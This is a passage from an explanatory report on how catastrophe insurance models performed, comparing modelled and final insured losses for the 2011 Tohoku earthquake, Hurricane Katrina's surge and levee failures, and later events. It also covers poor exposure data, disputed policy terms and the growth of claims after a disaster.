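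The wrong maximum had a much smaller effect on shaking. According to Verisk, recordings of the 2011 earthquake show that shaking stops growing in proportion to magnitude for the largest earthquakes. The government's later hazard model treats every earthquake above 8.3 as an 8.3 when calculating the shaking at a site. A magnitude 9 earthquake shakes a much larger area, but it doesn't shake each building 11 times as hard. The fault was also offshore, and most modern buildings withstood the shaking well.

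### Estimated and final losses

Swiss Re puts the final insured loss at about $35 billion. The modelling firms' estimates covered different kinds of loss:

| Estimate | Insured loss ($ billion) | What it covers | $35 billion divided by the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR, first estimate | 15–35 | Property damage, without tsunami | 1.4 |
| AIR, 24 March | 20–30 | Property damage from shaking, fire and tsunami | 1.4 |
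| EQECAT | 12–25 | Earthquake and tsunami | 1.9 |
| RMS, 11 April | 21–34 | Property damage from shaking, fire and tsunami; lost business income; ships, aircraft and railways; life insurance | 1.3 |

AIR's two estimates have the same midpoint, but only the second includes the tsunami. AIR Worldwide's *Tohoku Earthquake* (2011) divides the second estimate into $11–21 billion for shaking and fire and $8.0–9.7 billion for the tsunami. The midpoint for shaking had fallen from $25 billion to $16 billion, and the tsunami made up the difference. Some of the fall may have come from AIR moving damaged buildings from the shaking total to the tsunami total. The rest suggests that the first shaking estimate was too high, which partly hid the omission of the tsunami.

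RMS's total was higher than AIR's second estimate mainly because it covered more. It included $3–8 billion for life insurance and $2–3 billion for ships, aircraft, railways and cars, as well as claims from companies that lost income when Japanese suppliers shut down. For homes, co-operatives, and commercial and industrial property, RMS expected $16–23 billion, less than AIR's $20–30 billion for the same classes. Neither firm included the Fukushima nuclear accident or the government's share of household claims.

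The ratios are uncertain because Swiss Re's $35 billion may or may not include the government's share of the claims. Japan's government reinsures household earthquake policies, and Tabucchi and Grossi put its share at 555 billion yen, or about $6.7 billion. If the $35 billion includes that share, private insurers and co-operatives lost about $28 billion, which falls within both AIR's second range and RMS's. If not, they lost about $35 billion, which is above AIR's second range and almost exactly at the upper end of RMS's.

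Tabucchi and Grossi compare RMS's estimates with claims reported about a year later for three classes of business. Their residential figures exclude the government's share.

| Class | Estimate, April 2011 (billion yen) | Reported by April 2012 (billion yen) | Reported loss divided by the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 330–460 | 670 | 1.7 |
| Co-operatives | 540–710 | 890 | 1.4 |
| Life insurance | 250–670 | 201 | 0.4 |
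| All three | 1,120–1,840 | 1,761 | 1.2 |

Losses in every class fell outside their estimated ranges, but the total fell inside its range because the errors partly cancelled. Tabucchi and Grossi say the overall estimate tracked well and credit the experience of RMS's staff. The evidence for this is limited because little public data on commercial and industrial losses was available at the time.

They attribute the low residential and co-operative estimates to RMS's data on insured property, which is a failure of the exposure module. The terms of Japanese household policies may have magnified the error. A policy paid 5% of the sum insured when damage was between 3% and 20% of the building's value, and 50% when it was between 20% and 50%. It therefore paid ten times as much for 21% damage as for 19%.

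The life estimate was too high largely because nobody knew how many people had died. When RMS published it, the authorities had confirmed about 13,000 deaths and listed another 14,600 people as missing. A year later, the dead and missing together came to about 18,900.

These results suggest that the models were moderately accurate on the post-event test, with a ratio between about 1.3 and 1.9 if Swiss Re's figure is comparable. But they failed the event-set test, because their event sets contained no magnitude 9 earthquake on this trench.

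That omission did not affect the post-event estimates, for which the firms had satellite images of the flooded land and shaking records from more than 380 stations. AIR and RMS used such data to map the tsunami and then estimate the damage, although neither had simulated tsunami losses in Japan before. Much of the accuracy therefore came from work done after the disaster, which could not have helped an insurer set premiums in 2010.

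AIR's head of research, Jayanta Guin, told PropertyCasualty360 that its model had done "extremely well" on insured losses, and that losses of this size should not have surprised the industry. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar add that insurers prepare for amounts of loss, not particular earthquakes. This defence is fair for a reinsurer that covers the whole country, because most of Japan's buildings stand further south and an earthquake near Tokyo could cost as much without reaching magnitude 9. But it does not hold for an insurer with many properties on the Tohoku coast, whose modelled tsunami loss was zero.

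The models left out the tsunami, and estimates of its share of the insured property loss vary. AIR's 2011 estimate was about 36%, taking the midpoints of its ranges, while Cotality's later model gives about 15%. Even a model that predicted the losses from shaking perfectly would therefore have underestimated the total by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6.

### Liquefaction at Christchurch

On 22 February 2011, seventeen days before the Tohoku earthquake, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck Christchurch, New Zealand. It was an aftershock of a magnitude 7.1 earthquake on a previously unrecognised fault. Stein and colleagues cite a finding that the shaking was much stronger than the hazard map had indicated for the next 10,000 years.

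Insurers paid heavily for liquefaction, in which loose, wet soil loses its strength during shaking and buildings sink or tilt. In *Swiss Re*, an article for the rating agency A. M. Best, Green (2012) reports the reinsurer's view that loss models had traditionally undervalued this damage. Swiss Re's head of earthquake risk also told Green that modellers calibrate earthquake frequencies on long-term averages, so the models work poorly in the months after a large earthquake, when aftershocks are common.

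Green puts the insured loss from the February earthquake at $12 billion. Swiss Re now gives about $30 billion for Christchurch. The later figure may include other earthquakes in the same sequence, so the increase may not all be loss creep. By contrast, Swiss Re's figure for Tohoku was $35 billion in January 2012 and has not changed since.

The Tohoku earthquake released about 11,000 times as much energy as the Christchurch earthquake, but on these figures the insured losses were similar. Christchurch was much closer to the fault, and Green reports that insurance covered 80% of the damage there. In Japan it covered about a sixth.

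### Changes to the models since 2011

Swiss Re had built its own tsunami model for Japan by January 2012 and planned to extend it to other countries. AIR Worldwide released a new model for Japan in 2013 and described it as the industry's first to include tsunami, liquefaction and the fires that follow an earthquake. By 2026, according to Swiss Re, catastrophe models allowed several connected parts of a major fault, such as the one off Tohoku, to break together.

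The government's committee also raised its maximum magnitudes. Its 2019 model, which Verisk adopted for most of the faults between plates, allows earthquakes of up to magnitude 9.2 in the Nankai Trough, south of Japan's main island, and in the Kuril Trench to the north. Verisk used claims from 2011 to build vulnerability curves, which relate flood depth to damage.

One correction lowered some of the modelled losses. Before 2011, modellers had no recordings of shaking from a magnitude 9 earthquake in Japan, so they extrapolated from smaller ones. Verisk found that the extrapolation overestimated the shaking, especially the slow motion that affects tall buildings, and its revised model shows a lower risk of extreme losses from the largest earthquakes. A modeller who had added a magnitude 9 to the event set in 2010 would probably have overestimated the damage from shaking and still missed the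 tsunami.

The new maximum is still uncertain. Kagan and Jackson's range of corner magnitudes extends to 9.7, and an earthquake of that size would release about six times the energy of a 9.2. Stein and colleagues report that after 2011, officials warned towns near the Nankai Trough of a possible 20-metre tsunami. Nobody could say how likely such a tsunami was, only that it would be rare, perhaps occurring once in a thousand years.

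## Storm surge and levees that failed: Hurricane Katrina 2005

Modellers left the tsunami out of their Japanese models partly because they trusted the sea walls. American modellers had already made a similar mistake with the levees of New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005, and within three days water covered more than 80% of the city.

South-eastern Louisiana had experienced winds like Katrina's before. *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* (Andersen, Battjes et al., 2007), a review for the American Society of Civil Engineers, lists 12 earlier hurricanes of Category 3 or above that struck the region or nearby after 1851, or about one every 13 years. One of them, Betsy, left 60,000 people homeless in 1965. Any reasonable event set for Louisiana would have contained a storm with Katrina's winds, but the models assigned the wrong damage to such a storm. The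 event sets for Tohoku, by contrast, had no earthquake of the right size.

### Why a storm's wind category predicts its surge poorly

A storm surge is a temporary rise in the sea along a coast. Wind causes most of it by dragging surface water towards the shore until the weight of the piled-up water balances the push of the wind. For a steady wind over a shallow sea of even depth, the textbook approximation is:

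rise = (air density × drag coefficient × wind speed² × distance) / (water density × gravity × depth)

With a typical drag coefficient of 0.0025, a Category 3 wind of 50 metres per second blowing over 100 kilometres of sea 20 metres deep raises the water by about 12 feet. A Category 5 wind of 70 metres per second does the same over 50 kilometres. The weaker storm raises the water as much because it is larger. A storm's category depends only on wind speed, so it leaves out the size of the storm and the depth of the sea.

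Low air pressure adds to the surge. Andersen and colleagues give a rule of thumb of one foot of water for each inch the barometer falls, which came to about 3 feet for Katrina. The storm also struck at high tide, and waves raised the water further.

The category at landfall also does not reflect the storm's earlier strength. Katrina was a Category 5 hurricane a day before it came ashore as a Category 3, and the water it had set in motion did not subside as fast as the wind. Katrina was also very large. Lorsolo and Ramanathan (2015), writing for AIR, report hurricane-force winds more than 100 miles from its eye.

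A typical Category 3 surge is 9 to 12 feet, but Katrina's reached almost 30 feet on parts of the Mississippi coast. According to the National Academies, it was the highest ever measured in North America, which puts it above the surge from Camille, a Category 5 hurricane that struck the same coast in 1969. In *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats*, a talk for RMS, Ellingson (2007) notes that people had treated Camille as the worst case and stayed in houses outside the official flood zones. 235 people died in Mississippi.

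### How the models of 2005 treated water

Most hurricane models at the time concentrated on wind. Those that simulated surge estimated flooding only at the coastline, as Kneuer warned shortly after the storm. In October 2005, Insurance Journal reported that AIR's model included surge but not inland flooding because most insurers did not cover inland flooding, although many commercial and motor policies did.

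Karen Clark says in *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Naik, 2025) that Katrina's surge had much more impact than the models had assumed for a Category 3 hurricane. This suggests that modellers had tied surge too closely to wind category.

Naik writes that the models overestimated the levees' strength, while Clark wrote in 2015 that the models did not address breaching at all. The result is much the same for an insurer, because a model that stops the water at the levee assigns zero probability to a breach.

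Models that left out inland flooding also missed damage that would have occurred without a levee breach. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed most of the defences, estimated that if the levees had held and the pumps had worked, rain and water pouring over the levees would still have caused about $10 billion of damage to buildings and other private property. Actual damage of this kind was $21 billion.

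### How the floodwalls failed

The Corps set up a task force to investigate the failures and asked the civil engineers' society to review its work. Andersen and colleagues, who did the review, describe two ways the defences failed.

Most of the breaches began when water ran over the levees and walls and washed away the soil on the land side, which the Corps had not armoured against erosion. The defences were too low partly because the Corps had designed the main system for a hurricane with 100-mile-an-hour winds, and Katrina's were about 127 at landfall. Builders had also measured some heights from the wrong reference level, and the ground had since sunk. The peak surge generally rose only 1 to 3 feet above the levees and walls, and along one canal the walls were up to 3 feet lower than intended.

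Four major breaches opened in I-walls before the water reached the top of the walls. I-walls are thin vertical walls set into the crest of an earthen levee to raise it without taking more land. At the 17th Street Canal, a 450-foot section gave way when the water was about 5 feet below the top of the wall and well below the level it was supposed to withstand.

Engineers measure the stability of such a wall by its factor of safety, which is the soil's resistance to sliding divided by the force pushing on the wall. The wall fails if the factor drops below 1. The designers of the 17th Street wall aimed for 1.3, although the Corps's later guidance calls for at least 1.4 to 1.5. They also assumed the soil could resist 0.19 tons per square foot, when its average strength near the breach was about 0.13. That error alone would reduce a factor of 1.3 to roughly 0.9.

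The second error concerned the wall's movement. As the canal rose, the water pushed the wall away from the soil on the canal side, and more water filled the gap. That soil no longer helped hold the wall, and the water in the gap added to the pressure on it. Andersen and colleagues estimate that this lowered the factor of safety by about 30%, enough to eliminate the safety margin even if the soil had been as strong as the designers thought.

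The same kind of gap contributed to the other three early failures. At the northern breach on the London Avenue Canal, it lowered the factor of safety from about 2.0 to 1.0. At the southern breach, water seeped through the sand beneath the levee, lifted the marsh layer above the sand, and carried the sand away. The gap increased the water pressure there.

The Corps had evidence of the problem. In a 1985 field test, an I-wall bent nearly 3 inches at ground level, and the researchers wrote that failure "may have been imminent". In the late 1990s, computer modelling of the same test showed how a gap would open between the wall and the soil and fill with water, but nobody rechecked the existing walls.

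The pumps also failed to limit the flooding. Some operators had left because their stations could not withstand a hurricane. The storm cut the electricity, and floodwater ruined equipment. The few stations that ran had about 16% of the region's pumping capacity and were not in the worst-flooded areas. Even if every pump had worked, they could not have removed so much water, and they would have discharged it into the canals that had breached.

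### One breach probability and several failures

An insurer can reduce much of this engineering to one number, the probability of a breach given the surge. Suppose a surge large enough to threaten the city has an annual probability of 1%, and a breach would cost insurers $25 billion. The average annual loss from the flood is:

0.01 × probability of a breach × $25 billion

A breach probability of 5% gives an expected loss of $12.5 million a year, and one of 80% gives $200 million, so an insurer with a perfect model of the hurricane could still be wrong by a factor of 16. The exceedance probability curve changes just as much. The flood is a 125-year loss at 80% but a 2,000-year loss at 5%, which an insurer that plans for the 100-year or 500-year loss will ignore.

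A breach probability can also hide a weakness that several walls share. If four floodwalls each have a 5% chance of failing in a given surge, and they fail independently, all four will fail in one such surge out of 160,000.

Now suppose the 5% comes from doubt about a design that all four walls share. There is a 5% chance that the design is flawed and each wall has an 80% chance of failing. Otherwise the design is sound and each wall has a 1% chance of failing. Each wall's overall failure probability is still about 5%, but all four now fail together in about one surge out of 49, more than 3,000 times as often as before.

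This is common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several safeguards at once. In the example, the chance that at least one wall fails drops from 19% to 9% because the walls fail together. The insurer would face fewer but much larger floods, and would not see the difference by checking each wall's average failure rate.

In New Orleans, the designers had overlooked the water-filled gap on three canals. The low design wind speed and the sinking ground also affected many parts of the system. The pumps had a different design from the walls, but the same storm broke the walls and disabled the pumps, so a modeller could not have counted the pumps as an independent second defence.

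RMS's *Risk Management Solutions expects economic loss to exceed $100 Billion* (2005) described the hurricane and the flood as two separate catastrophic events. This separation was useful for adding up the damage, but it would be dangerous in a catastrophe model's set of simulated events, where the two could be treated as independent. If a hurricane and a levee failure each had a 1% annual probability and were independent, both would occur in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If the hurricane caused the levee failure, both would occur nearly as often as the hurricane itself, or about once in 100 years.

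RMS then began to promote the idea of a "Super Cat", which it defined as a massive disaster in which losses amplify, correlate and feed back on one another, according to Insurance & Technology's *Tracking Super Cats* (2005). Ellingson adds that the secondary consequences can cost more than the original event. He gives "containment failures" as one sign of a Super Cat, and his examples from Katrina include a ruptured tank that spread 672,000 gallons of crude oil over a suburb.

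Modellers in 2005 had no published breach probability because nobody had quantified the risk of the New Orleans levee system. Andersen and colleagues compare the system with federal guidelines for major dams, which would have required a rate of roughly one failure in 100,000 to one million years. The system failed catastrophically within 40 years, though one failure cannot establish a rate. Modellers could hardly have discovered the weak soil under one canal, but they could have compared the Corps's 100-mile-an-hour design hurricane with the stronger storms in their own event sets. Any of those storms that pushed water over the levees should have produced some flooding in the models.

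### The estimates and the final loss

PCS published its last estimate of Katrina's insured loss in August 2007. Lorsolo and Ramanathan report it as more than $41 billion, from over 1.7 million claims. The figure excludes losses to oil platforms and the $16.3 billion that the federal flood programme paid. The table uses $41 billion as the final loss.

| Estimate (2005) | Insured loss ($ billion) | What it covers | $41 billion divided by the estimate or its midpoint |
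|---|---|---|---|
| RMS, at landfall | 10–25 | Made before the New Orleans flood | 2.3 |
| EQECAT, by 2 September | 9–17 | Nominally wind only | 3.2 |
| AIR, by 2 September | 12–26 | Nominally wind only | 2.2 |
| RMS, 2 September | 20–35 | Wind, coastal surge and oil platforms | 1.5 |
| RMS, 9 September | 40–60 | As above, plus the New Orleans flood | 0.8 |
| PCS, 4 October | 34.4 | Insured property in six states | 1.2 |

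RMS's 2 September estimate also drew on surveys of surge damage (Insurance Journal, 2005). Claims Journal (2005) reported the increase to $40–60 billion on 9 September, though some later accounts date it to the 10th. RMS attributed $15–25 billion of that total to the New Orleans flood. The last row comes from ISO's *Preliminary Estimate Puts Insured Losses from Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 Billion* (2005).

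A fair test of the 2 September estimates has to exclude New Orleans flood losses from the final loss and oil platform losses from RMS's figure. *Katrina could cost insurance industry $55 billion, research says* reports that the consultancy Towers Perrin estimated all marine and energy losses at $4–6 billion. Subtracting $5 billion for the platforms lowers RMS's midpoint from $27.5 billion to $22.5 billion.

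The insured flood loss is harder to establish. RMS's midpoint estimate was $20 billion, which would leave $21 billion for everything else. That is close to Kneuer's estimate of the onshore wind loss, which he thought would be similar to Andrew's loss of $22 billion in 2005 dollars.

But RMS's flood figure looks high. AIR Worldwide (2005) mapped the flood block by block from aerial photographs and estimated total property damage in New Orleans at $22.6 billion, regardless of who paid. The federal programme paid part of that. RMS may have included lost business income, but its range still implies that private insurers would pay most of the flood's cost.

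A later simulation by Lorsolo and Ramanathan gives a lower figure. They modelled Katrina striking the property that existed in 2014 and estimated an insured loss of $59 billion if the new defences failed and $46 billion if they held. The difference is 22% of the larger figure. Applying that share to Katrina's $41 billion insured loss in 2005 gives $9 billion. This is probably too low for the 2005 flood, because water would have come over the levees even if they had held.

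| Estimate of 2 September | Midpoint without platforms ($ billion) | Ratio if insured flood was $20 billion | Ratio if insured flood was $9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQECAT | 13 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| AIR | 19 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| RMS | 22.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The scope correction therefore explains much of the miss, but probably not all of it. Miscoded commercial property was another cause. AIR's ratio may not need the correction, since Guin told Insurance Journal that AIR's initial estimate accounted for the New Orleans flood. If so, the correct ratio for AIR is 2.2.

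The midpoint of RMS's last revision, $50 billion, was 22% above the final loss, and the top of its range was almost 50% above it. The final loss was only just inside the range. The two figures were closer in scope this time, because RMS also left out the federal flood programme, as Digital Insurance's *RMS on Katrina* confirms. If the estimate still included about $5 billion for marine and energy losses, removing them reduces the midpoint's overshoot to 10%.

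All these figures come from the post-event test. The models had done worse before the storm, when insurers were using them to buy reinsurance. Claims Journal's *Lloyd's Comments on Cat Models* cites analysts who said most models implied that Katrina should have cost at most $10 billion. If so, the models were too low by a factor of about four, although the article does not name them or describe how the analysts matched Katrina to a simulated storm.

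In 1992, the models had already simulated Florida hurricanes with losses as large as Katrina's $41 billion. Clark argues that insurers relied too heavily on their probable maximum losses and so overlooked concentrations of property in regions that did not determine those figures. For example, if an insurer's 100-year loss comes from a Florida storm, the insurer can double its business in New Orleans without changing that figure much.

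### Surge models since Katrina

Hurricane Ike confirmed in 2008 that wind category is a poor guide to surge. Ike was a Category 2 storm when it reached Texas. The typical surge for that category is 6 to 8 feet, but the water rose 15 to 20 feet on the coast east of Galveston. The National Hurricane Center removed surge heights from the hurricane scale in 2010.

By the time Sandy struck New Jersey and New York in 2012, at least one event set included surges as high as Sandy's. The insurance broker Lockton counted 2,300 simulated storms in RMS's model for the area Sandy struck, according to PropertyCasualty360. Of these, 62 produced a surge of 16 feet or more, the height Sandy's surge reached in places such as Staten Island.

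This count does not give the frequency of such a surge, because each simulated storm has its own annual rate. It also does not show that the model correctly estimated the losses from those 62 storms, and loss estimates were where the models of 2005 had gone wrong. Lockton's analyst argued against dismissing the models entirely but warned that they could still miss sources of loss, particularly in areas with a short historical record.

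Modellers now simulate surge with hydrodynamic models, which divide the sea and coastal land into cells and calculate, in short time steps, how wind, pressure and gravity move water between cells. The simulation follows the storm from the open sea, so the calculated surge depends on the storm's size, track and earlier strength as well as its wind at landfall.

AIR's version also simulates the New Orleans defences, which the Corps rebuilt for $14.5 billion. Lorsolo and Ramanathan explain that each levee has a probability of failing under loads both below and above its design standard, and that water can run over a levee without breaking it. This corrects the omission of 2005. In their rerun of Katrina, the water stays well below the tops of the new levees, so the city would flood only if walls again failed below their design level.

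They publish a loss for each outcome but no probability of failure. Their two figures imply an expected insured loss of $46.7 billion if that probability is 5%, and $56.4 billion if it is 80%. The difference is modest because wind causes most of the insured loss in either case. Total damage varies more, from $71 billion if the defences hold to $105 billion if they fail. Private insurers would pay only $13 billion of the extra $34 billion, so a model can estimate their losses quite accurately but provide little information about the city's. As in the example of the four walls, the result for many levees also depends on whether the model includes shared causes of failure.

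Hurricane Ida tested the new defences in 2021. *Hurricane Katrina* (2025), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, credits the rebuilt levees, stronger building standards and wider federal flood cover with materially reducing the losses. Levees and building standards can prevent damage, while flood cover mostly changes who pays for it.

Catastrophe models remain weak on inland flooding. In 2024 Hurricane Helene caused floods and landslides in the mountains around Asheville, North Carolina. The insurance broker Jencap, quoted by Naik, said that traditional models had focused on the coast and underestimated the potential for severe inland flooding. Many homeowners there had no flood insurance because they lived outside the official risk zones. Clark describes a vicious circle in which insurers will not sell flood cover without good models to price it, so they collect little of the claims data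 that modellers need to improve the models.

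## Wrong property data, disputed policy terms and claims that kept growing

After Katrina, the modelling firms blamed their low estimates partly on the property data and policy terms that insurers supply, while many insurers blamed the models.

### How a wrong entry changes the modelled loss

In a talk for AIR, *The Impact of Poor Exposure Data on Catastrophe Analyses*, Davis (2009) gives the example of a building that would cost $225,000 to rebuild but that the insurer has recorded at $150,000. If a storm destroys 30% of the building's replacement value, the damage is $67,500, but the model calculates $45,000.

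The construction code can matter even more. AIR Worldwide (2005) states that light metal buildings are more than three times as vulnerable to hurricane winds as reinforced concrete ones. Suppose Davis's building is light metal, but someone coded it as reinforced concrete, so the model applies 10% damage instead of 30%. The table adds a $10,000 deductible.

| Entries in the insurer's records | Modelled damage | Modelled payment |
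|---|---|---|
| All correct | $67,500 | $57,500 |
| Value too low | $45,000 | $35,000 |
| Wrong construction code | $22,500 | $12,500 |
| Both errors | $15,000 | $5,000 |

The deductible magnifies the errors, as it did after Northridge. The low value reduces the modelled damage by 33% but the insurer's modelled payment by 39%. Together, the two errors make that payment too low by a factor of 11.5. Anderson (2009), in *Input to Catastrophe Models*, a talk for RMS, describes this effect and adds that policy limits shrink errors, though this effect is usually weaker. If the true and modelled losses both exceed the limit, the modelled payment equals the true one.

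Insurers that don't know a building's construction often enter a default, which can bias the result even if the default is right on average. Suppose half the buildings in a portfolio would lose 30% of their value in a storm and half would lose 10%. An insurer that codes them all as an average type gets the total damage right, at 20%. But with a deductible of 15% of the value, it will pay 15% on the weaker buildings and nothing on the others, or 7.5% on average, while the model subtracts the deductible from the 20% average loss and calculates 5%.

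Some errors cancel across a portfolio. In Anderson's sample, better data raised one account's average annual loss by 82% and lowered another's by 45%. For whole portfolios, RMS reported changes of up to 30%, according to Insurance Journal (2009). Errors cancel less when they aren't random, and Anderson warns that some people enter a building's true details when these lower the modelled loss and "unknown" when they would raise it. Undervaluing a property is also convenient because a higher value probably means a higher premium, as Clark told Naik.

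The modelling firms had an interest in drawing attention to bad data, but academic work also finds that bad data matters. Born, Dumm and Johnson (2023) modelled the 34 buildings on the Northridge university campus at the time of the 1994 earthquake. They varied the buildings' locations, heights and construction types, and found that accurate information on some inputs was critical and that the inputs interacted.

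### The records that insurers had in 2005

After Katrina, RMS found that insurers' exposure data was "outdated, incomplete, poorly resolved and miscoded", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina indicates shortfalls of cat models* (2005). "Poorly resolved" means insurers knew a building's location only roughly, for example by postal code.

AIR published figures that November, after reviewing data from companies with more than half of the US property market. Nine in ten of the commercial properties it reviewed had recorded values well below its own estimates of the rebuilding cost. Insurers' average values ranged from 20% to 80% of those estimates, so correcting them would multiply the modelled damage by 1.25 to 5. Most companies lacked the construction type or use of the building for more than a third of their policies. Many policies that covered several sites listed only one address,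 typically the headquarters.

Some insurers had apparently entered the policy limit as the building's value. Davis describes a $100 million building with a $50 million limit. If a storm does 25% damage, the loss is $25 million, all of it within the limit, but a model run with the limit as the building's value calculates only $12.5 million.

Other entries were obviously wrong. Anderson mentions about 5,000 locations coded as bridges, including an apartment building. *Exposure Data Quality's Impact on Reinsurance Pricing* (Rhoads, 2009) lists a 14-storey wood-frame building and a three-year-old house with a 15-year-old roof.

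The best-known case is Mississippi's floating casinos. Jayanta Guin of AIR said that the casino barges had often been wrongly classified as normal buildings, according to Business Insurance's *Historic storm helped improve, promote catastrophe models*. Companies had put the gambling floors on barges because the state's 1990 gambling law allowed casinos only on the sea or the Mississippi River, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. Katrina wiped out all 12 casinos on the coast, according to Insurance Journal (2008), and 11 later reopened on land after legislators changed the law.

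InsuranceNewsNet's *Commercial Market Reassessed, Remains Strong Following Katrina* reports that insurers usually covered a floating casino within a larger account for a hotel or casino on land. This may explain some of the miscoding. But the article also quotes an industry source who said that underwriters did understand the risk. They had relied on engineering data suggesting that many of the barges could withstand surges of 12 to 16 feet. Katrina's surge was far higher on parts of that coast, so correct codes would not have helped an insurer that believed those figures.

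Casino losses were large, but they cannot explain most of the shortfall in the industry-wide estimates. The casino company Harrah's had $1.5 billion of property insurance losses from Katrina and two later hurricanes, including losses to hotels, restaurants and shops, according to Treasury & Risk (2006). Even if Katrina had caused all of those losses, they would be less than 4% of the storm's final insured loss of $41 billion. Other companies also lost casinos, but the midpoints of the early wind-only estimates were about $14–28 billion below the final loss.

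### How much the bad data explains

The modellers argued in their defence that inaccurate data produces inaccurate results, as AIR's Peter Dailey told ProgramBusiness. AIR had good evidence for this. An insurer can estimate its loss by running its own property records through the model. It can also take the modelled loss for the whole industry, which is based on AIR's own property database, and multiply it by its market share. AIR Worldwide reports that the market-share method, though cruder, was more dependable after Katrina. If both methods used the same hazard and vulnerability modules, the insurers' records probably caused the difference.

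If AIR's estimate for the whole industry came from its own database, errors in insurers' records can't explain why that estimate was too low, though they can explain why individual companies were surprised by their losses.

Karen Clark has blamed both the property data and the models. In November 2005, as head of AIR, she said that modelled losses were only as accurate as the exposure data. By 2015 she ran a rival firm and wrote that the failure to enter floating casinos and similar property did not explain all the misses. She also blamed the surge models and the way insurers used the results. She told ProgramBusiness that criticism of the models was "partly justified" because their Gulf Coast estimates were too low, especially for certain types of construction. Her emphasis changed when she changed firms, but the two positions are compatible. In 2025 she told Naik that the data on commercial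 buildings was still astonishingly poor.

RMS's own study of Katrina supports her criticism of the vulnerability curves. It concluded that buildings in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama were more vulnerable to wind than similarly built ones in Florida, which had a stricter building code, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2005). A curve fitted to Florida claims would therefore underestimate the damage to a Mississippi house, even if the insurer had coded the house perfectly. In *The final blow*, RMS's Claire Souch told Nacif about a roof that was officially able to withstand a Category 5 hurricane but came off in Category 2 or 3 winds. RMS later recalibrated its model on $25 billion of claims.

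Rhoads, who worked for the reinsurer Harbor Point, still considered poor data the main cause. After Hurricane Ike in 2008, he put the model error at about 25% for personal policies, 50% for light and medium commercial ones and at least 80% for heavy commercial ones. Data quality worsened in the same order. But heavy commercial buildings are also more varied and harder to model, so the pattern could reflect either poor data or weaknesses in the models. Rhoads also quotes an insurer that blamed weak building codes, old roofs and tree damage that the models handled badly.

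### What a policy pays after the storm

Policy terms can be hard to code even before anyone disputes a claim. Anderson shows a power company's policy with a $15 million excess (the amount the customer bears) for most losses. The wording doesn't make clear whether the excess applies to each site or to the whole policy. Suppose a storm does $4 million of damage at each of ten sites. The insurer pays $25 million if the excess applies once, and nothing if it applies to each site. Anderson guesses from the size of the excess that it applies to the whole policy, but recommends asking the underwriter.

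Katrina led to a much larger dispute over the cause of damage. Standard home and business policies from private insurers covered wind but excluded flood (Claims Journal, *RMS*, 2005). Suppose wind did $40,000 of damage to a house insured for $200,000, and the surge then swept the house away. The insurer owes $40,000 if it can show which damage the wind did, but $200,000 if a court attributes the whole loss to wind. The surge may leave little of the house to examine, and an owner without flood insurance has a financial incentive to attribute the loss to wind.

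*Modeling Lessons Learned From the 2005 Hurricanes* (Lalonde, 2006) gives AIR's estimate that surge and flooding caused $43.9 billion of damage, insured and uninsured. The federal flood programme paid $16.3 billion, which leaves about $27.6 billion for owners and private insurers. If courts and settlements had moved a tenth of that from owners to insurers, the insured loss would have risen by $2.8 billion, or about 7% of the final total. A model could miss that increase even if it simulated the wind and water perfectly.

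Insurers may also pay more than the policy requires. Robert Muir-Wood of RMS told ProgramBusiness that political or other pressure can lead insurers to cover losses they normally exclude, and that an insurer overwhelmed with claims may settle some at a higher cost. Ellingson adds that insurers relax their checks for exaggeration and fraud, and Lalonde says they sometimes pay more to avoid bad press. A Munich Re manager told Nacif that models cannot explicitly include this expansion of coverage, and Kneuer notes that models reflect changes in claims handling only implicitly. Modellers who calibrate on past claims therefore carry into their models the legal and political conditions under which insurers paid those claims.

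### Loss creep after Irma, Jebi and the Italian hail

A reported loss can grow because claims information arrives late or because the original estimate was wrong. Late information alone should not bias an estimate, because a forecaster can allow for claims still to come. Later revisions should then go down about as often as up. In *Examining Loss Estimates* (Schneidmiller, 2025), Steve Bowen of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says that some estimates fall, but that losses, especially from thunderstorms, now more often creep up. If he is right, the first estimates are biased low.

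Five days after Hurricane Irma struck Florida in September 2017, AIR estimated the insured loss in the United States at $25–35 billion. By early October, PCS had published a much lower figure and Florida's insurance department had counted only $4.6 billion, according to Carrier Management. In Carrier Management, Clark concluded that 25 years of updates had not made traditional hurricane models more accurate, and recommended a newer type of platform. But Insurance Insider's *European cedants must get on top of loss creep* later called Irma a $30 billion storm, the midpoint of AIR's range. AIR's ratio of actual to estimated loss would then be 1.0, or lower if the $30 billion includes Irma's damage in the Caribbean.

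Florida's $4.6 billion was therefore mostly the result of late information, and Clark judged the model too early. But Insurance Insider also blames Irma's loss creep on a "litigation cottage industry". Lawsuits can raise the cost of a claim without revealing any new wind damage. If litigation added a fifth to the cost, the loss without it would have been $25 billion. AIR's midpoint would then have been 20% too high, and the litigation costs would have hidden the error.

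Typhoon Jebi struck Japan in September 2018, and actual claims again differed from the modelled losses. In Intelligent Insurer's *RMS' modelling grows broader following Typhoon Jebi, says Asia director* (2019), JB Dumerc, a sales director at RMS, attributed the reported gap to a difference in scope. He said the press had expected the modelled figure to include everything, while RMS's clients knew they had to add other losses themselves, such as those from specialty insurance, cars and business interruption.

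By Dumerc's account, neither late information nor a faulty wind model caused the gap. But he gave no breakdown of the claims, so his explanation is hard to check, and it suits a firm that sells the model. RMS could have added an allowance for these losses without waiting for claims, as it did after Typhoon Faxai in 2019.

The creep was larger after the hailstorms that struck northern Italy in July 2023. CRESTA, an industry data organisation, first estimated the insured loss at $2.2 billion, but it eventually reached nearly $6 billion, or 2.7 times as much, according to Swiss Re's *Tackling the toxic loss creep issue in European NatCat events*.

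Some of the information was late because the storms struck during the holidays, so owners took time to discover the damage, and because there were too few loss adjusters for such a wide area, according to Insurance Insider's *Data shortfalls to blame for European nat-cat loss creep*. But the holidays cannot explain most of the growth. ProgramBusiness' *Swiss Re Estimates Insured Losses from Severe Thunderstorms at $60B in 2023* (2023) reports that Swiss Re put Italy's losses at just over $3.3 billion that December. If the two figures are comparable, about 70% of the increase came after December, when most owners had been home for months.

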